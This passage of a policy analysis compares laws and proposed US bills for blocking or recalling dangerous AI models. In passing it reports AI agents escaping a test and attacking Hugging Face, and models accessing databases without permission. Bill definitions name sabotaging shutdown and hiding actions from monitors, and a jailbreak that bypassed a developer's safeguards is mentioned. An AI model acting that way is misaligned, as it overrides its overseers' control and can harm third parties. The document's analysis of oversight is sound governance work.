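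A year after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace took a more hopeful view of the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report by 13 writers led by Scott Singer, describes it as a way to gather evidence. Regulating too early may lock in bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed, so the law requires companies to disclose what they know and lets the state check it. The report finds that previously hypothetical risks were documented during the year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission.

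But little of the system for checking companies' claims exists yet. The Carnegie paper recommends that California strengthen the organisations that evaluate models, make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. It treats basic choices as still open, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. The paper thus accepts much of the critics' argument, since a law that trusts companies first and verifies their claims later depends on that verification. The public will not see even the state's anonymised summaries of incident reports until 2027. Some of the paper's contributors now work for organisations with a direct interest in the law. One writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

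New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have forbidden a developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. From January 2027, when the law takes effect, large developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

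CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, with similar legislation in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, although the federal government has opposed state regulation. The original New York bill would have come closest to banning dangerous releases, but the developer would have been the first to judge whether a release was dangerous, and the state would have had to sue to enforce the law.

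### The powers compared

| | European Union | Britain | China | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Notify the Commission | Nothing; testing by agreement | Security assessment and registration | Publish safety documents |
| Can officials order a withdrawal? | Yes | Not for dangerous abilities | Yes | No |
| Grounds | Breach of the act; systemic risk | None | Breach of content, data or security rules | None |
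| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | None | Suspension, and fines under other laws | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York |
| Appeal | EU courts | Not needed | Reconsideration or a lawsuit, rarely attractive | State courts decide any fine |
| Use by early December 2026 | Requests for information | None | Approvals granted and withheld | California's duties in force; New York's start in January 2027 |

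The table excludes Italy's orders because they are based on data protection law. But they are the only orders from these Western authorities that have made a leading chatbot unavailable to a whole country.

### Models served from abroad

Most leading models run on servers in the United States or China, so authorities elsewhere usually deal with a foreign developer. The AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. DeepSeek's argument that it had no Italian operations would not exempt it from the act. It is less certain that EU officials could make DeepSeek, which is based in Hangzhou, comply.

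The easiest case is a developer with local customers, staff and bank accounts. It can block a country within hours, and it has something to lose if it refuses. How much it has to lose depends on the penalty. Suppose the Commission requests a withdrawal from a developer that earns a share $s$ of its worldwide turnover $T$ in the EU. Staying out of the market for $d$ days costs it about $sT \times d/365$ in sales. The largest fine is $0.03T$. The two are equal when

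$$d = \frac{0.03 \times 365}{s} \approx \frac{11}{s}$$

If the developer makes a fifth of its turnover in the EU, its lost sales equal the fine after about 55 days. If the withdrawal lasted longer, a company that cared only about money might prefer to pay the fine and keep selling. This simple estimate counts sales instead of profit and assumes that customers buy nothing else from the company in the meantime. A company that openly defied the Commission would also risk further fines and lose the trust of large customers. Still, the fine looks rather small as a way to enforce a permanent recall.

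If the developer ignores the order, officials can, where national law allows, ask app stores to remove the app, cloud companies to stop hosting the model, and internet providers to block the site. China's powers are the most complete. Its 2023 rules let the internet regulator have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese law, and the country already runs a national filtering system. In an open country, many users will get round a block with a VPN. That may be tolerable if the aim is to protect ordinary people's data, but a block will not stop a skilled attacker.

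If a model's weights can be downloaded, an authority can still order local companies to stop offering it and can keep it out of banks, hospitals and government offices, which have to obey their regulators. But private copies would remain, so the Commission could not fully carry out an Article 93 "recall" of an open-weight model.

Officials may also need the cooperation of the developer's home government. The Commission can demand a model's weights for an evaluation, but sending them from California to Brussels would be an export. If the US Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement like the one of 12 June, the developer could face an EU fine for refusing access and American penalties for granting it. The Commission could reduce this conflict by testing the model on the developer's servers, though Commission officials would still be foreign persons under US export law.

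All these powers concern models offered locally. An agent running in a San Francisco laboratory can attack a server in Paris even if its model was never for sale in Europe. French police could investigate the break-in as a crime, but a market regulator would have no product to withdraw.

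## Proposals for a legal power to block or recall models

Congress has never passed a law for taking a dangerous AI model off the market, so in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export rules instead. On 23 July, House members introduced two bills that would create a legal power to do this. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the power to the Commerce Secretary, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security. Under both bills, a developer could still launch a model without approval, but officials could order the developer to stop offering it.

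In its June essay, the Foundation for American Innovation complained that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. Even officials did not seem to know which safety standards would make them comfortable with a broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. A statute would have to set that standard and specify who applies it, on what evidence and for how long, and who can appeal. The table compares the two bills on these points, along with the Center for American Progress's plan for Congress to give the president a temporary power with safeguards.

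| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Center for American Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models? | Those above $10^{26}$ training operations | Those that took over $100 million of computing and earn at least $500 million a year | Frontier models, open or closed |
| Who decides? | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary | The president |
| What justifies an order? | An "imminent catastrophic risk" | An incident that has already happened outside testing | Left to Congress |
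| How long does it last? | Up to 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | No end date | Temporary |
| Who is told? | Congress within three days; the public once the order is final | Congress and, where practicable, the model's users | Disclosure is mandatory |
| Who hears an appeal? | Commerce, then a court once the order is final | Homeland Security, and the federal appeals court in Washington | The courts, and possibly Congress |

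A developer that defied an order would face fines of up to $10 million a day under the FRONTIER Act and $20 million a day under the Kill Switch Act. The FRONTIER Act also allows prison sentences of up to ten years for wilful violations, which executives would find much harder to accept than a fine their company could pay.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants the government to act earlier, during training. In June he argued that Executive Order 14409 should go further and require tests for cyber risks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, gives an early outline of a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the labs. The government could block risky training, and a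 developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

### Which models and which dangers

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power covers every developer of a model above the computing threshold, whatever the developer's size. Commerce could raise the threshold by regulation but could not lower it. That is a serious flaw, because developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations to train today would two years later take

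$$\frac{1.5 \times 10^{26}}{3^2} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{25}$$

The later model would be just as dangerous, but Commerce could not act against it unless Congress changed the law. The Kill Switch Act avoids this problem by having Homeland Security revise the Act's definitions every year, either broadening or narrowing them.

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", so the risk has to exist now, but the disaster can be some way off.

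The Kill Switch Act requires an actual incident, in which a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid what it was doing from a monitor, pursued an unintended goal, or caused at least 10 unintended deaths or $100 million of unintended damage. Officials would have less room to act on suspicion alone, but they might have to wait until people had died before acting against a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen.

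The bill may not cover the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, although the press presented it as a response to that attack. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents had escaped from a test. Homeland Security could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The bill's text is dated 13 July, before the press reported the attack, which may explain why it doesn't clearly cover the case.

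### Who decides, and on what evidence

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary must set out in writing the facts and reasons for a final order. If Commerce has published relevant test methods, it must also apply them and attach the results. The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but appoints that official and can overrule them.

Much of the evidence would come from private evaluators licensed by the Commerce Department. Every developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years would have to retain one. The evaluator would report at least every six months, and would also cover models that only the developer's staff use. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours.

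The standard for these routine reports is lenient. A developer passes if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. A hypothetical model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage has an expected loss of $100 million, so it would pass easily if it brought its users a few billion dollars of benefits. Many people would not want to take that gamble. An emergency order does not depend on this balance, so the Secretary could still stop the model if the risk was present and material.

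The embedded evaluators Amodei proposes would have much the same access as employees. They could see a model long before its release, or one the company never intends to release, and they would be less likely to be surprised than an evaluator who visits twice a year. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators voluntarily.

The Kill Switch Act has no equivalent system for gathering evidence before an incident. Homeland Security would act through the head of CISA, after consulting Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The department could demand documents and testimony, but the bill does not require it to give the developer written reasons.

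### Time limits, publication and appeal

The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary start with a provisional order of at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing, Commerce must hand over the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. The Secretary can then issue a 90-day final order and renew it any number of times, with a new written finding each time.

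No court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had made it final, except to hear claims that the law itself is unconstitutional. If the Secretary let the order lapse instead, no court would ever rule on it, just as none ruled on the June controls.

The Kill Switch Act gives a developer 48 hours to ask Homeland Security to reconsider an order. The department then has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request counts as refused. The developer can also go to the appeals court within 60 days of the order, and the bill does not require it to wait. This bill therefore offers a faster route to a judge, but an unchallenged order could last for years. A better law would combine the quick appeal with the FRONTIER Act's expiry dates.

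The Center for American Progress wants disclosure and access to the courts whatever legal authority the government uses, which would include export controls. Its suggested congressional override is harder to carry out because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote. Congress would have to pass a law, which the president who issued the order could veto. Congress could avoid this problem by having orders expire unless it approves them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a similar requirement in an earlier bill, under which the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of advanced AI but Congress would have to approve it before it took effect.

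### Prospects in Congress

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Neither bill appears to have moved since the summer. Both will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them.

Both bills have sponsors from each party. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan based the FRONTIER Act on a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act, which they released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours of its release. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, and ArcaMax reports that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over this idea. The FRONTIER Act overrides fewer state laws, mainly those on disclosure, audits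 and incident reports for catastrophic risks, but has no end date for overriding them. Members from California and New York may object because their states have passed such laws.

Democrats will control both houses from January. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that their leaders have joined calls for legislation but could face a chilly response from the White House. A bill would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Trump has little reason to sign a law that only limits what his officials already do. A version of the FRONTIER Act might have a better chance, since it would also give those officials a power with a firmer legal basis. Amodei's own plan has less support so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes its reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

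### Capture by large developers

David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The usual worry is that only large companies can afford to comply. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replies that the bill covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. The bill's thresholds mostly support this claim. A start-up that trained a frontier model would have to do little more than publish a report at launch and promptly report serious incidents.

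Large developers can also back a weak law to head off a stronger one, and there is better evidence for this kind of capture. In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises it. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act, and only if the harm came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control, but not from a chemical weapon. The draft would also override some state laws and let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

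Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. That is plausible, because a narrow power could replace the loosely worded powers officials now use. The draft was also weaker in places than Anthropic's June proposal. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the June framework would have assigned evaluators to companies, to stop them from choosing lenient ones, and would have overridden state laws only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

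Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft put the June ideas into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and objects that even an opening offer anchors the negotiation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

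OpenAI's proposal has a similar weakness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the test methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else depends on. Congress needs the developers' technical advice, but these drafts are a good reason for Congress to write the blocking power and the clause on state laws itself.

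### Political abuse

The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* warns that the Trump administration would decide when to use the Kill Switch Act. The Center for American Progress says it is easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's outputs as a condition of its release.

A statute with a narrow purpose is harder to abuse. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to connect an order to mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage, and political views in a model's output would not qualify. A Secretary who wanted to hurt a company could still issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement, keep its model offline for several weeks before an election or a share sale, and let the order lapse before any court reviewed it. The bill forbids a second provisional order on the same facts, so the Secretary would have to cite different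 facts to do this again.

Supporters can reply that the administration took two models offline in June without any of these limits. That is a good reason to pass a law, but not to leave the gap in this one. Congress could close most of it by letting a judge suspend a provisional order within a week, or by requiring the agreement of a technical official whom the Secretary cannot dismiss.

A law would do less to limit informal pressure. Under the FRONTIER Act, any other government action to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk is unenforceable. This would protect a developer that refused a request like the one OpenAI received over GPT-5.6, but not one that agreed because it wanted to stay on good terms with the White House.

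### China and open weights

The harm from a delay depends on what officials delay and for how long. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model, but not compared with the American lead. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July that the best open-weight model trailed by 4 to 7 months in cyber ability, and the wait would equal between 30 and 75 per cent of that gap. The actual loss should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with older models and the company could still sell the new one. But a developer that made several such leaps in a year would have to wait each time, while a Chinese competitor would not. Amodei accepts part of this objection, as he argues against a pause partly because authoritarian states could build powerful AI first. He therefore pairs the slowdown with talks with China and continued export controls.

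An emergency order carries less of this risk because it applies to one model and expires. Its main harm would be to customers, some of whom might switch to a Chinese model.

Models with open weights are harder to block or recall. An order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, but not a hobbyist who has already downloaded the weights and works alone. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their models, but no developer can shut down a copy on someone else's computer.

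Officials would therefore have to act before a developer publishes a model's weights, and the FRONTIER Act may not give them time. The Act treats the release of weights as a change that requires a new public report, but the developer can publish the report and the weights together. Requiring 30 days' notice to the government would fix this for American developers. Moonshot AI, which is based in Beijing, could ignore such a rule, but American cloud companies that host its models could not easily do so.

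### Free speech and slow rulemaking

The First Amendment limits officials' power to block a model before its release. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before anyone can hear it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how this doctrine might apply to AI.

They first ask whether a model is speech. Training algorithms probably count as speech, because engineers write them and discuss them with each other. A model's weights instruct a machine and can't be read by people, so they probably don't count. Text that someone produces with a model is probably that person's speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on these questions, so they advise lawmakers to assume strong free-speech protection.

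If a model counts as speech, an outright ban comes close to a classic prior restraint. The government would then have to prove "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That test comes from the Pentagon Papers case, in which the government failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. A licensing scheme is easier to defend if it has clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify a refusal.

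The FRONTIER Act meets some of these conditions. It defines the harm, sets deadlines and puts the burden on Commerce at the hearing. Its weak point is again court review, because a developer could wait more than a month for a judge, who could then overturn the order only if it was arbitrary or unlawful.

If the government orders a model blocked or recalled because of particular content, such as instructions for making a pathogen, it needs a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Mark and Scher think the government could meet this test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even peaceful training, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. Mark and Scher expect a court to accept a comparison with that case more readily for biological weapons than for loss of control, which may seem too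 speculative.

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court relied on in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), agencies also need clear permission from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's own reading of its powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency can run an approval system for AI.

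Even with legal permission to act, an agency may be too slow. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 more for review of the final rule. The total can reach 210 to 240 days, not including drafting, and a new questionnaire for developers can take over 200 days to approve. Anthropic launched Fable 5 only 63 days after it announced Mythos Preview. Congress can shorten the process, and Mark and Scher want it to write exceptions into the law.

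The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce 180 days to write its main rules, with public comment. The emergency power doesn't depend on those rules, so the Secretary could use it on the day the bill became law. But Commerce would have published no test methods by then, and the Secretary could issue a final order without the technical assessment that is supposed to support it.

### The events of 12 June under the FRONTIER Act

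If the FRONTIER Act had been fully in force when Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, and training them had taken more than $10^{26}$ operations, Anthropic would have published its risk assessments by launch day. The company would not have needed approval to launch, so the later quarrel over whether officials had given it would not have mattered.

Anthropic would probably not have had to report the weakness that Amazon found. The bill requires reports of stolen weights, actual harm, loss of control and deception by a model, and a jailbreak found by a researcher is none of these. Commerce could, however, have ordered an extra assessment from Anthropic's evaluator to check whether the bypass also worked on flaws that only Mythos 5 can exploit.

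Under the bill, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to make a preliminary finding on 12 June that the models posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amazon's results alone fall well short of a billion dollars of damage, so Lutnick would have needed to argue that the bypass opened up everything Mythos 5 could do. Anthropic would have replied that weaker models gave the same help, and the bill is unclear about whether that matters. It covers help with a cyber weapon only if that help "is not publicly available". But its separate exclusion for public information counts only sources "other than a foundation model", so Commerce could have said that GPT-5.5 was irrelevant.

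Before issuing the order, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic notice, a chance to fix the problem and some form of hearing, or explain in writing why there was no time. The bill sets no minimum time for these steps, so officials might have claimed that their 90-minute deadline was enough. The order would have been much more useful to Anthropic than the real letter, because it would have had to describe the danger with reasonable precision, name any repair that would remove it and state the conditions for lifting the ban. The bill also allows narrow orders, so Lutnick could have restricted programming requests on Fable 5 and left Mythos 5 running for its partners, without sorting anyone by nationality.

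Congress would have received the order and its preliminary basis by 15 June, whereas four House members were in fact still asking for the facts on 18 June. Anthropic could have requested a hearing on 13 June and received a decision by 13 July. It could also have applied to have the order lifted as soon as its new classifier was ready, and Commerce would have had 14 days to answer. The real controls ended on 30 June, so the models might have been offline for about as long as they actually were.

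Under the FRONTIER Act, Lutnick could not have threatened to restore the controls if Anthropic broke a promise, because a new order would have required an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic would have had less reason to promise so much, and the settlement would probably have been different.

Lutnick might still have avoided the act. It bars officials from using other legal powers only when they are acting in substantial part because of an imminent catastrophic risk, and in his letter he cited diversion to foreign military intelligence. He could have sent the same letter and said that catastrophic risk played no part in his decision. Anthropic could then have gone straight to court and cited what officials had said about the jailbreak. Legion LegalTech, the customer that did sue, could not have done the same, because the act gives that right only to the developer.
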